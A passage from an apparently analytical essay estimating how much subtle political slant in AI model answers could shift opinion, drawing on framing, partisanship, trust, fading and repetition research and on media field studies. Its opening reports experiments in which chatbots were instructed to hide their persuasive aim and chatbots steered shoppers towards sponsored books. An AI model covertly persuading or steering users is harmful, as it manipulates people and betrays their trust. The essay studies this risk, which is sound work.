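The upper limit could still be too low if people resist persuasion only when they recognise it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this with GPT-5.6. All participants read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting a policy, and the chatbot had the same instructions in every group. One group received no further notice, another saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

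Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with the label. People who had seen the instructions moved by only 6.3 points and reported arguing back more. The label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

Two other experiments are consistent with this. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%, and participants wrote and argued more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored books. The researchers suggest that shoppers may have noticed the "Sponsored" labels on some products without recognising the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Most shoppers kept their book even after learning what the chatbot had been doing.

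If hiding the purpose doubles the effect, a figure from people who knew the purpose could be half the effect of hidden persuasion. The American election result may be too low for this reason, because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The British conversations need less correction, since the most effective instruction told the model to conceal its goal. The purpose of the written messages was probably easy to recognise, so doubling would raise their upper limit from 0.25 to about 0.5.

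That ceiling looks too high for a single answer. Shu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did not tell readers that the texts were slanted, and the effects were still only about 0.2 to 0.26. Readers' lower resistance may have made up for weaker arguments in those texts, but it evidently did little more. A ceiling of 0.25 is therefore a better working figure, though the effect of hidden slant could exceed it on some issues.

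None of these experiments varied emphasis and awareness separately. Researchers could do so by writing a balanced text, a slanted text and an open argument from the same facts, and telling half the readers of each which way it leans. If the slanted text had little effect even on readers who had not been told, arguments would matter more than resistance, and the true effect of subtle slant would be far below the upper limit. If the slanted text moved those readers nearly as far as the open argument did, but had much less effect on readers who had been told, a large part of the danger would come from readers not noticing the slant.

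## Allowing for prior opinions, party loyalty and trust

The estimates so far are averages over everyone who read a text. A landlord who has fought rent caps for years may respond to a slanted answer very differently from a student who has never thought about them. Political scientists disagree about how much such differences matter. Some expect people to resist arguments that threaten their opinions or their party's position. Others find that people on both sides usually move towards an argument by similar amounts.

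### Readers who argue back

Motivated reasoning means judging information by whether it suits one's existing beliefs or party. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, looked for it in two studies with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student rated the strength of eight arguments about gun control or affirmative action, four on each side. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside, but most still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. When the students in the second study listed their thoughts, they wrote more about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of it was critical. In a separate task, students chose which arguments to read from a grid that named the source of each. The most knowledgeable third chose sources on their own side 70 to 75% of the time.

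Taber and Lodge also measured attitudes before and after the students read the arguments, and fitted a line to the results:

attitude after = constant + slope × attitude before

Students end up as far apart as they began if the slope is 1, and further apart if it is above 1. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27. Two students who began 0.40 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 would end about 0.51 apart, even though both had read the same balanced set of arguments. Students with weak opinions did not polarise in this way.

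On this theory, the landlord would look for flaws in an answer that favoured tenants, while a tenants' campaigner would accept it without much thought. But the evidence for polarisation is weaker than the evidence for biased ratings. It comes from groups of about 40 students, with no control group that gave its opinions twice without reading any arguments, so just thinking about affirmative action might have made some students' opinions more extreme.

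### What a party label adds

Party loyalty could produce the same resistance on issues that people have thought little about. Slothuus and de Vreese (2010), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Issue Framing Effects*, showed Danes a news article about letting private companies provide more home care for elderly people. They varied how the article framed the proposal and whether it named the Social Democrats or the Liberals as the party behind it. The favourable version, for example, had the same text whichever party it named. Frames attributed to a party had more influence on issues where the parties were in conflict, and readers could shift in the opposite direction when a frame came from a party they disliked.

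Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, tested whether a party label could outweigh a better argument. In spring 2011 they gave 646 American Democrats and Republicans one argument for and one against offshore drilling, then did the same for the DREAM Act, a bill offering citizenship to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children. Another 138 people had already rated how effective the arguments were, so the researchers could pair a strong argument with a weak one. For drilling, the strong argument in favour was about jobs and cheaper petrol, and the weak argument against was about overstretched regulators.

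Among participants who read only this pair of arguments, Democrats became more favourable to drilling by nearly 19% of the opinion scale and Republicans by 14%, compared with a control group that read nothing. Other participants read the arguments and were also told that Republicans in Congress tended to favour drilling and Democrats tended to oppose it. Democrats who were told that the parties were not far apart still moved 15% towards drilling. Those who were told that the parties were far apart and united moved almost 13% against it, a difference of 28 points. They also rated their own party's weak argument as the more effective one.

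The experiment had 13 groups, so each figure for Democrats is based on only about 26 people, and the true swing could be much smaller or larger. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure because it appeared on both issues and in both parties.

### Partisans who move together

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that motivated reasoning poorly describes how people respond to persuasive information. In his view, Democrats and Republicans may start far apart, but an argument for immigration raises support a little in both groups, and an argument against it lowers support by a similar amount. He bases this on 23 survey experiments, including Hopkins and Mummolo's.

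Coppock mainly disputes backlash, in which a message pushes people further from the position it argues for. In the published version of the book, he concludes that backlash is rare or nonexistent and that earlier evidence for it came from weak research designs. Even Taber and Lodge found the most famous of these studies unconvincing, a 1979 experiment on the death penalty in which Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people whether their views had become more extreme instead of measuring the views before and after. *Updating in Parallel under Threat* (Georgarakis, 2021) supports Coppock with four experiments on 9,110 Americans, which covered terrorism, the pandemic and climate change. People changed their views slightly in the direction of the information, whatever their politics.

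Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested the role of party loyalty most directly, in an experiment described in *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023). In September 2021, more than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden gave their opinions on some of 24 issues, including the death penalty and tariffs. Before each question, they saw their party leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that the CIA had concluded that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence.

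Learning the leader's position changed people's opinions, but the message moved them about as much when they knew their leader disagreed with it as when they did not. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes people as treating the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the experiment in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found the results robust, but a reanalysis can't show whether other messages would have worked as well. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that real leaders' positions usually come with talking points from partisan media, which their participants did not see.

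People with different party loyalties and prior opinions do not always move by the same amount. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that AI-written messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points more than strong Republicans, and human-written messages about 4 points more. The AI messages also had more effect on people who already supported the policy. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that treating groups as moving by similar amounts on average is an approximation that can fail for a particular message.

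### How both findings can hold

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate party cues (information about where the reader's party stands) from arguments (reasons for a position) and from readers' opinions of those arguments. Readers can call an argument weak and still move slightly towards its position, so the biased ratings in Taber and Lodge's study do not prove that the arguments failed to persuade. Coppock explicitly leaves party cues out of his theory.

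Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, a message in favour of a rent cap raises support by 0.3 points, and learning that one's party opposes the cap lowers it by 0.5. Someone who receives both ends up 0.2 points lower. Without the message, the drop would have been 0.5 points, so the message raised support even though it seems to have backfired. An experiment can reveal this only if some people learn their party's position without seeing the message, as they did in Tappin and colleagues' study.

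Druckman and colleagues had no such group. Democrats in their study moved 19 points towards drilling without party positions and 13 points against it when the parties were far apart. If the strong argument had kept its full effect, the party cue would have needed to shift opinion by 32 points to produce that difference. That seems too large, because Republicans moved only about 10 points towards their party's side when the arguments were equally strong and the parties were close together. The argument therefore probably lost some of its force, although the groups are too small to say how much. Druckman and colleagues accept that people may simply have followed the cue.

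Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, tested the effects of both endorsements and information in ten experiments on 85,191 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020, telling people that Trump endorsed a vaccine reduced the share who intended to get it by 9 points on average, lowering intentions among Democrats but raising them among strong Republicans. In October 2022, information about an expected winter surge and the benefits of vaccines and boosters raised the share of unboosted people who intended to get a booster by more than 8 points, with no significant difference between the parties. However, only three of the five information experiments were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than 10 points between the parties' responses, which is a wide margin for effects of this size.

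People can also resist information without backlash. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, the political scientist Andrew Little says that motivated reasoning will often weaken the effect of information, but that it is hard to predict a reversal. Druckman adds that Coppock neither measured people's motives nor examined how they search for information. A slanted answer may therefore persuade some readers less than others, but there is little reason to expect it to push readers who disagree with it the other way.

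### An answer without a party label

An assistant's answer about rent caps does not normally come with a party's endorsement, so it most resembles the texts that Druckman and colleagues showed without party positions. In that condition, members of both parties followed the stronger argument. Shu and colleagues' liberal summaries also shifted the opinions of liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts.

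The starting range therefore needs little or no further deduction for party loyalty. According to Druckman and colleagues, most framing studies have used frames that were unattributed or came from a news organisation. Both Republicans and Democrats took part, so the averages already include whatever resistance partisans offer to unlabelled text, and deducting for it again would count it twice.

An answer can contain a party cue even if nobody has endorsed the answer. An assistant may say that Democrats generally favour a rent cap and Republicans oppose it, or describe where two Senate candidates stand. That information could push Democratic and Republican readers in opposite directions. The average shift might then be close to zero while the gap between the parties grew, so a study of such answers should report results for each party.

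Detailed answers may weaken these cues. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) used two large experiments with American adults to study why party cues matter much more in some settings than in others. The NOMIS Foundation reports that factual details about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, while making people think harder did not. Party loyalty should therefore affect readers less when an answer explains how a rent cap would work than when it only lists who supports it.

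### Familiar issues and pretreatment

Readers can also know an issue so well that they learn nothing new from a slanted answer. Pretreatment is exposure to the same message before a study begins. Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined this problem in a 2012 article on political communication experiments. In a city whose newspapers have already covered the lost flats for months, another text about them may have no measurable effect. The argument may have persuaded people earlier, but the small effect is the right figure for predicting what one more exposure will do.

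A simple model shows why familiarity matters. In it, a person's opinion is the average of the points they have in mind, with +1 for each one in favour of the rent cap and −1 for each one against. A newcomer knows one point on each side, so their average is 0. An answer that adds a new point in favour raises it to 1/3, or about 0.33. The same answer moves someone who already knows ten points on each side from 0 to only 1/21, or about 0.05, so the effect on the newcomer is seven times as large. Real readers don't weigh every point equally, and the ratio depends entirely on the invented numbers, but each new point should matter less to someone who already knows many.

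Slothuus found no framing effects among people with strong political values or among the least politically aware. People who pay little attention to politics may not take in a frame or connect it to the issue. This probably applies less to someone who has just asked an assistant about a subject and wants to understand the reply.

People can also know little about a policy but connect it to a familiar political conflict. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* concerns little-known proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Republicans' policy preferences barely changed whatever the frame or source, seemingly because they were already sceptical of climate policy. Among Democrats, messages from their own party raised support for combining geoengineering with emissions cuts only from 62% to 65%. People may be easier to persuade about an obscure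 local zoning rule than about an obscure climate technology.

AI use creates a pretreatment problem of its own. Researchers would now have difficulty finding a control group that has never read a chatbot's account of a political issue. If participants have already absorbed the slant in those accounts, one more slanted answer may seem harmless. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing new or obscure issues, but the results would apply less well to issues such as abortion and gun control.

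### Trust in the source

A frame's effect also depends on who presents it. In another 2001 article, *On the Limits of Framing Effects: Who Can Frame?*, Druckman gave people the same frames from sources they were likely to trust or distrust. In one experiment the source was either Colin Powell, the former general who became secretary of state that year, or Jerry Springer, a talk show host. In another it was either the *New York Times* or the tabloid *National Enquirer*. The frames shifted opinion only when they came from the credible source.

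Many people apparently trust AI assistants enough to be persuaded by them, but this trust can be weakened. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested how much that trust matters. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round discussion with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, for example about the benefits of rent control or the harm done by trade deficits. The researchers told the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

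Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI can be biased and that developers try to correct this, but wasn't told which side it favours. Two other groups read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The stronger of these two warnings also included a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

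| Message before the conversation | Average change in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| Light warning of bias against the reader's party | −0.93 | 23% |
| Strong warning of bias against the reader's party | −0.86 | 28% |

The strong warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. It worked about equally well whether or not people trusted AI, and regardless of how much they knew about the topic. People who saw the warning argued more with the chatbot, as the theory of motivated reasoning predicts.

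The true reduction could be somewhat larger than 28%. The researchers selected people who said they at least moderately agreed with a belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.20 points of the change in each group, the chatbot's real effect would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.66, a reduction of 34%. Even then, about two-thirds of the effect would have remained after a warning designed to make the chatbot look like a political opponent.

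This result seems compatible with Tappin and colleagues' finding that party cues don't reduce persuasion, because their cue told readers only that their own leader disagreed with the argument, while the warning gave people a reason to distrust whoever was making it. Readers who learn that a report on lost flats was written by someone working for the other side have a reason to doubt its honesty, which they wouldn't get from learning that their own party opposes a rent cap.

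Pretreatment may have affected this experiment too. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, perhaps because they had heard complaints about "woke AI". The warning's effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). If many Republicans already distrust ChatGPT, a left-leaning answer may have the least effect on them, even though their opinions are the furthest from it.

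### What unnoticed slant avoids

Readers who see an assistant as neutral have no such reason to resist. A subtly slanted argument can therefore have its full effect on them, although it may be weaker than open advocacy. The default figure of 0.07 to 0.14 already describes readers who had received no warning, so unnoticed slant is not a reason to raise the estimate.

Noticing a slant did not seem to protect Fisher and colleagues' participants from it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that both warnings of bias against the reader's party reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice about bias. Believing that the source is working against one's own side seems to matter most. A label such as "AI can be biased" might therefore do little to reduce persuasion. Repeated attacks on an assistant as a tool of the other party, however, could make people resist its accurate answers as well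 as its slanted ones.

If a share *s* of readers believe that the assistant is biased against their party, and each responds as people did after the strong warning, the average effect should be multiplied by:

1 − 0.28 × *s*

If a quarter of readers believe this, the multiplier is 0.93. Distrust has to be widespread before it changes the average much.

### Adjusting for the issue

For an obscure issue not tied to a familiar party conflict, the default estimate can stay at 0.07 to 0.14. It came from accounts of events that few participants knew much about, so raising it for unfamiliarity would count that effect twice.

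The estimate should be lower for a familiar partisan issue, but the evidence does not give an exact multiplier. In Lin and colleagues' work, a chatbot moved likely Trump voters only 0.3 to 0.4 times as far as conversations about legalising psychedelics moved opinions, which would suggest a multiplier in that range. But a preference between two famous candidates is probably harder to move than an opinion about a policy, and Tappin and colleagues found that messages still worked across many familiar issues. The default estimate also partly reflects familiar subjects already, since Shu and colleagues asked about strikes and curricula in general. Halving the estimate is a reasonable compromise, though multipliers from a third to 1 (no reduction) are still plausible.

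| Issue and reader | Multiplier | One default answer against a neutral one (d) | Shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure issue, assistant seen as neutral | 1 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points |
| Obscure issue, assistant seen as biased against the reader's party | 0.72 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 2.0 to 4.0 percentage points |
| Familiar partisan issue, assistant seen as neutral | about 0.5 | 0.035 to 0.07 | 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points |
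| Familiar partisan issue, assistant seen as biased against the reader's party | about 0.36 | 0.025 to 0.05 | 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points |

The last row multiplies the two reductions, which assumes that distrust removes the same share of the effect on every issue. None of the rows applies to an answer that includes the parties' positions, because supporters of the two parties may then shift their opinions in opposite directions.

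## Allowing for fading, repetition and long exposure

Shu and colleagues measured the effect of a single AI-written text within minutes of people reading it. Most of the answers that might influence an election are read weeks or months before the vote, so the effect of any one answer may have disappeared by election day. But people who use an assistant every day may read answers with the same slant many times. The estimate therefore needs figures for retention (the share of an initial opinion shift that remains after a given time) and for how much each repetition adds.

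### How fast a single frame fades

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, asked 1,302 people about the Patriot Act, the law that widened American surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Participants gave their opinions twice, about ten days apart, on a seven-point scale. In the first survey, people who read a frame about preventing terrorism averaged 5.28, compared with 4.45 for a control group. In the second survey, the averages were 4.63 and 4.38. Retention is the second difference divided by the first:

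retention = (4.63 − 4.38) / (5.28 − 4.45) = 0.25 / 0.83 ≈ 0.30

About 30% of the effect remained, and Chong and Druckman could no longer distinguish it from zero. The control group has to answer both times because opinion can drift by itself. Here the control group's opinion fell by 0.07, so a comparison with its first answers would have put retention at only 22%.

By contrast, participants told to evaluate each statement as they read it kept roughly 80% of the effect. They probably formed an opinion of the law while reading and later remembered it, even if they had forgotten the statements behind it. The others had to put an answer together from whatever came to mind during the second survey.

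Users of AI assistants probably include both kinds of reader. Someone deciding how to vote on a rent cap may judge each point as it comes, while someone who is idly curious may not. If the initial effect is d = 0.14, an effect of about 0.11 would remain after ten days for the first reader and about 0.04 for the second. In an evenly divided city, those effects would be shifts in support of 4.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

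Results from other experiments differ on how quickly the effects fade. *What a difference a day makes?* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2011) describes earlier studies with opposite results. Tewksbury and colleagues could still detect the effect of a news frame after three weeks, but Druckman and Nelson found that theirs had gone after ten days. De Vreese also found no effect after two weeks, although participants had seen almost nothing else about the issue in the meantime. In *Getting real* (2011), Lecheler and de Vreese report their own test of duration, with 625 people. They measured opinion after one day, one week and two weeks, and called the effects "surprisingly persistent".

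A later Dutch experiment found much faster fading. Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of repetitive news framing on political opinions over time*, gave 296 people news articles about a proposal to spend more on care for the elderly. Some read a single article, which stressed either the advantages or the disadvantages. Immediately afterwards, readers of the two versions were 0.45 points apart on a seven-point scale, or about d = 0.42. The gap was 0.13 points after two weeks and had vanished after six.

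Retention after two weeks was therefore 29%, almost the same as in the Patriot Act experiment after ten days. The close match is partly luck, because with about 60 people left in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 100% from sampling error alone. The gap between the groups shrank almost entirely because the average among people who had read about the advantages dropped from 4.65 to 4.31. The other group's average barely changed, from 4.20 to 4.18. Everyone read an article before giving an opinion, so this stable average could mean that the negative article had a lasting effect or that it never had one.

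Framing effects may fade faster on contested issues than in any of these experiments. Lecheler and de Vreese, for example, chose a subject that newspapers were hardly covering, so that outside news would not affect the results. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of studies that followed people over time, concludes that most framing effects outlast the first exposure, but how long they last depends heavily on whether people also see competing frames. A reader who gets a slanted answer about rent caps during a referendum campaign will soon hear from the other side.

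### Why opinion pieces last longer

Newspaper opinion pieces have had more durable effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited nearly 3,600 Americans online and assigned them to read one of five published op-eds or none. All five argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax or vouchers for veterans' health care. Right after reading, people's opinions on the op-ed's subject had moved towards the writer's by 0.28 to 0.70 standard deviations, averaging 0.52. These figures compare one text with no text, so they do not need halving.

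About half of the effect remained after ten days. It hardly shrank between the tenth day and the thirtieth, although Coppock and his co-authors had expected it to keep shrinking. In a second experiment, on about 2,200 journalists, congressional staff and other professionals, the op-eds had smaller initial effects, about half of which also remained after ten days.

Ekins and Kirby worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that paid the participants and whose scholars wrote four of the op-eds. They had an obvious interest in finding that op-eds work. But the researchers registered most of their analyses in advance, and Cato agreed to let them publish whatever they found. About 31% of the online participants did not answer the final survey, but people who had read an op-ed dropped out at about the same rate as those who hadn't.

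To explain the sharp fall followed by a plateau, Coppock and colleagues suggest that the immediate effect has two parts. One is priming, which means that the text brings certain considerations to the front of the reader's mind. The other is information, which the reader keeps. In symbols:

effect at time t = information part + (priming part × share of priming left at time t)

For the average op-ed, an initial effect of 0.52 could consist of 0.26 from information and 0.26 from priming. If the priming disappears within ten days, the other 0.26 remains. Baden and Lecheler (2012), in *Fleeting, Fading, or Far-Reaching?*, similarly expect the effects of frames to last only if they leave durable traces in what a person knows.

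This account fits the difference between op-eds and the Patriot Act frame. It also fits the written messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, which kept about half their effect for a month. But it is an inference from how the effects faded, because the op-ed experiment did not separate information from priming. Open argument may instead encourage people to judge each point as they read, which would make op-ed readers similar to the participants who kept 80% of the effect of the Patriot Act frame.

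If information is what lasts, how long the effect persists depends heavily on the type of slant. When a slanted answer gives the same facts as a balanced one but puts one side first, there is little to remember, and most of the effect could be gone in a week or two. When an answer leaves out the lost flats, the effect will shrink only as its readers hear about the flats elsewhere or readers of the balanced answer forget them. A reasonable working range is that 0.3 to 0.5 of the initial effect remains after a few weeks, with subtle changes of emphasis at or below the lower end.

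### A formula for repeated exposure

Repetition could make up for fading. Suppose that each slanted answer on an issue moves a reader's opinion by *e*, and that a share *r* of any accumulated shift survives until the next answer. Just after the first answer, the shift is *e*. By the second answer, it has faded to *re*, and the new answer adds *e*:

after 2 answers: e + re

after 3 answers: e + re + r²e

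after n answers: e(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Because *r* is less than 1, rⁿ gets closer to zero as the number of answers grows. The shift just after an answer therefore tends towards:

e / (1 − r)

At that level, each answer restores exactly what has faded since the previous one. The table uses the upper estimate for one default answer, d = 0.14.

| Share that survives to the next answer | After 2 answers | After 4 answers | After 10 answers | Limit |
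|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

In an evenly divided public, a shift of 0.20 would raise support by about 8 percentage points and a shift of 0.70 by about 26. The formula is very sensitive to *r*. If the effect fades slowly, a slant that has little effect in one answer could change opinion substantially over ten.

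*r* depends on the time between answers as well as on the reader. If 30% of an effect survives for ten days and fades at a steady rate, about 89% survives for one day. Someone who read a slanted answer about rent caps every day would end up with a shift of about 1.24, enough to raise support from 50% to 89%. If slanted media worked like this, almost every daily newspaper reader would agree with the paper.

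The weak point is the assumption that every repetition adds the full *e*, because a second answer about rent caps will mostly repeat the points in the first. At the opposite extreme, a repetition only restores whatever has faded. The shift just after each answer would then always be *e*, however many answers the person had read, so repetition would keep the effect from fading away but would not increase it.

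### Testing whether repetitions add up

In their repetition experiment, Lecheler and de Vreese showed 1,324 people a news article about the economic consequences of Bulgaria and Romania joining the European Union. One version stressed the opportunities and the other the risks. Some participants read a second article with the same frame and gave their opinion again 15 minutes, one day, one week or two weeks later, depending on their group.

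The table shows how far apart readers of the two frames were on a seven-point scale. The last column gives the gap that the formula predicts if the second article adds as much as the first. The prediction also assumes that the effect fades steadily to 29% of its initial size after two weeks, as in the elderly care experiment.

| Delay between articles | Gap after the first | Gap after the second | Predicted gap if effects add in full |
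|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.62 |
| 1 day | 1.25 | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| 1 week | 1.53 | 1.78 | 2.35 |
| 2 weeks | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.03 |

The 15-minute result is the strongest evidence against the assumption. Hardly anything can fade in 15 minutes, so the gap should have nearly doubled, but it did not change. People who have just answered a question may repeat their answer to be consistent, which would hide some of the second article's effect. This explanation is less convincing for the longer delays, where the gap also stayed below the prediction. The groups were small, between 21 and 46 people for each frame, so none of the figures is precise.

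*Framing politics* (Lecheler, 2010) describes the effect of repetition as consolidating, meaning that it keeps opinions where the first article put them. This is close to the second extreme, in which repetition only restores what has faded.

The elderly care experiment points the other way. While some participants read one article, others read four with the same frame: at the start, after a day, after a week and after two weeks. The gap between the positive and negative versions was 0.50 points after the first article and 1.12 after the fourth. To apply the formula to these uneven intervals, one adds up what should survive of each article by the end. At the same steady rate of fading, that is 29% of the first, 32% of the second, 54% of the third and all of the fourth:

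0.50 × (0.29 + 0.32 + 0.54 + 1) ≈ 1.07

If each repetition added as much as the first article, the predicted gap would be 1.07. The observed gap was 1.12, but it could easily be off by almost 0.4 in either direction, and the rate of fading is even less certain. If effects fade more slowly than assumed, repetitions that each add much less than the first article would produce the same gap. The growth was statistically significant only for the negative frame, which lowered support from 4.33 to 3.92.

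Reading four articles produced a gap of 1.12, a little more than double the gap straight after the first article. Comparing the 1.12 with the gap of 0.13 among people who had read one article two weeks earlier would also be misleading, because the people who read four articles had only just finished. It would make repetition look almost nine times as powerful as a single exposure.

Repetition also made the effect last longer than the formula predicts. Four weeks after the final article, the gap was still 0.48, or 43% of its peak. If it had kept fading at the earlier rate, only about 8% would have been left. People who had seen the same arguments four times had probably learned them, which fits the idea that information persists.

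The two experiments may be compatible if each frame has a maximum effect. The first article about Bulgaria and Romania had already produced an average gap of about 1.2 points, so a second may have added little because the effect was near its maximum. The first article about elderly care produced less than half that gap, which left more room for a second to increase it. A single weakly slanted AI answer also has an effect far below any plausible maximum, so repetition could multiply it. But a subtle slant may also have a lower maximum, since it gives readers less to learn however often they see it.

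According to Lecheler and colleagues, people in persuasion experiments have started to turn against a message after as few as three repetitions, though readers may tolerate more repetition in news articles, which look less like attempts to persuade. Readers might be similarly tolerant of repetition in an assistant's answers.

A competing frame also interrupts the process. Among people who read about the opportunities first and the risks two weeks later, average support fell from 4.46 to 3.51. That is close to the 3.45 among people who read about the risks both times, so the first article had hardly any lasting effect. When the articles were only a week apart, the first one still had an effect. Support was 3.97 among people who had read about both sides and 2.70 among those who had read only about the risks. The formula therefore applies only to someone who keeps getting the same slant and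 little else.

### Who accumulates the most

Lecheler and her colleagues repeatedly report that framing effects last longest among people with moderate political knowledge. The proposed explanation is that people who know little forget the frame, while people who know a lot have other arguments to draw on. If this were right, a model of repeated exposure would need a different *r* for each group.

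The figures from the elderly care experiment do not support that complication. Six weeks after the start, the estimated effect of the repeated frame was 0.45 points among people with low knowledge, 0.47 among those with moderate knowledge and 0.48 among those with high knowledge. The three estimates are practically identical, and only the middle one was statistically significant because it was more precise. Lecheler and de Vreese's other repetition experiment suggested a different pattern, in which the effect accumulated more among the most knowledgeable people over short delays. A single value of *r* is good enough for an estimate this rough.

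Given the two repetition experiments, the shift just after the latest of several slanted answers is probably between one and about two times the shift after the first. For default AI slant, that gives a range from 0.07 to about 0.3. At the low end, repetition only maintains the effect of a single answer. The high end requires several answers on the same issue within a couple of weeks, with nothing from the other side in between. No experiment supports the value of 0.70.

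### Newspapers at home

Survey experiments guarantee that people see a text. In everyday life, people skip articles, change channels and hear other opinions, so studies of ordinary media use are an important check on the experiments' results.

Coppock and colleagues describe two field experiments with newspapers. In the first, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) sent some Virginia residents the left-leaning *Washington Post*, others the right-leaning *Washington Times* and others neither. They found little evidence that this changed political knowledge, opinions about events or voter turnout, but receiving either paper increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. Slant is a poor explanation for that increase because the two papers lean in opposite directions, and the extra news itself may have mattered more.

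Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) compared the effects of exposure to newspaper stories in a laboratory and in the field. The stories had large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory, but in the field only one of 17 outcomes, an attitude, changed significantly, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Coppock and colleagues caution that many participants may not have read the papers they received, so neither study could reliably detect a modest effect.

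### Years of cable news

Cable television offers longer exposure and much larger samples. The conservative channel Fox News launched in 1996 and reached different American towns at different times. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared how voting changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had gained the channel and in similar towns that had not. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News.

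That figure covers everyone who voted in those towns, including people who never watched the channel. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they counted the audience. The range is wide because the same small effect on a town could come from a small effect on many viewers or a large effect on a few.

*Bias in Cable News* (Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, 2017) used Fox News's channel number to estimate how watching it affects voting. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies did not assign those numbers according to local politics. Where the channel's position led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share among them rose by 0.3 points. An extra hour a week would not necessarily add 7 points, because the first few minutes may matter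 most and people who watch for hours mostly agree with the channel already.

Martin and Yurukoglu also modeled how viewers choose channels and how their views then change. They estimate from this model that Fox News added about half a point to the Republican presidential vote in 2000 and more than 6 points in 2008. The channel's audience grew and its slant became more conservative between those elections, so the increase is not clear evidence that the effect accumulates with exposure. The larger figure also depends on the model's assumptions, while the channel-number result comes more directly from the data.

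In a randomised experiment reported in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week, during September 2020. The viewers who switched learned about events that Fox News had barely covered, and some of their attitudes became more moderate. Most of these changes had faded about two months later, after participants had largely gone back to their old viewing habits.

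This experiment is especially relevant to slant by omission. The two channels differed in which stories they covered and how they discussed them, and viewers changed their minds partly because they heard things that were new to them. The experiment also shows that strong partisans can respond to a month of unfamiliar coverage. But viewers switched from one slanted channel to another, so the effects need to be reduced in the same way as those of opposed frames.

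### Social media feeds

Experiments on social media have produced more null results. During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. Their *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports no significant effect on polarisation over issues, hostility towards the other party or political knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues describe an experiment on 23,377 users that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It had no measurable effect on eight attitudes specified in advance.

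These were large experiments on real accounts, so they are strong evidence against the idea that any change in the information people see will soon change their politics. But neither tested a feed that leaned consistently towards one side. Typical liberal and conservative users each saw less content from their own side, and the researchers mainly looked at whether people became less polarised.

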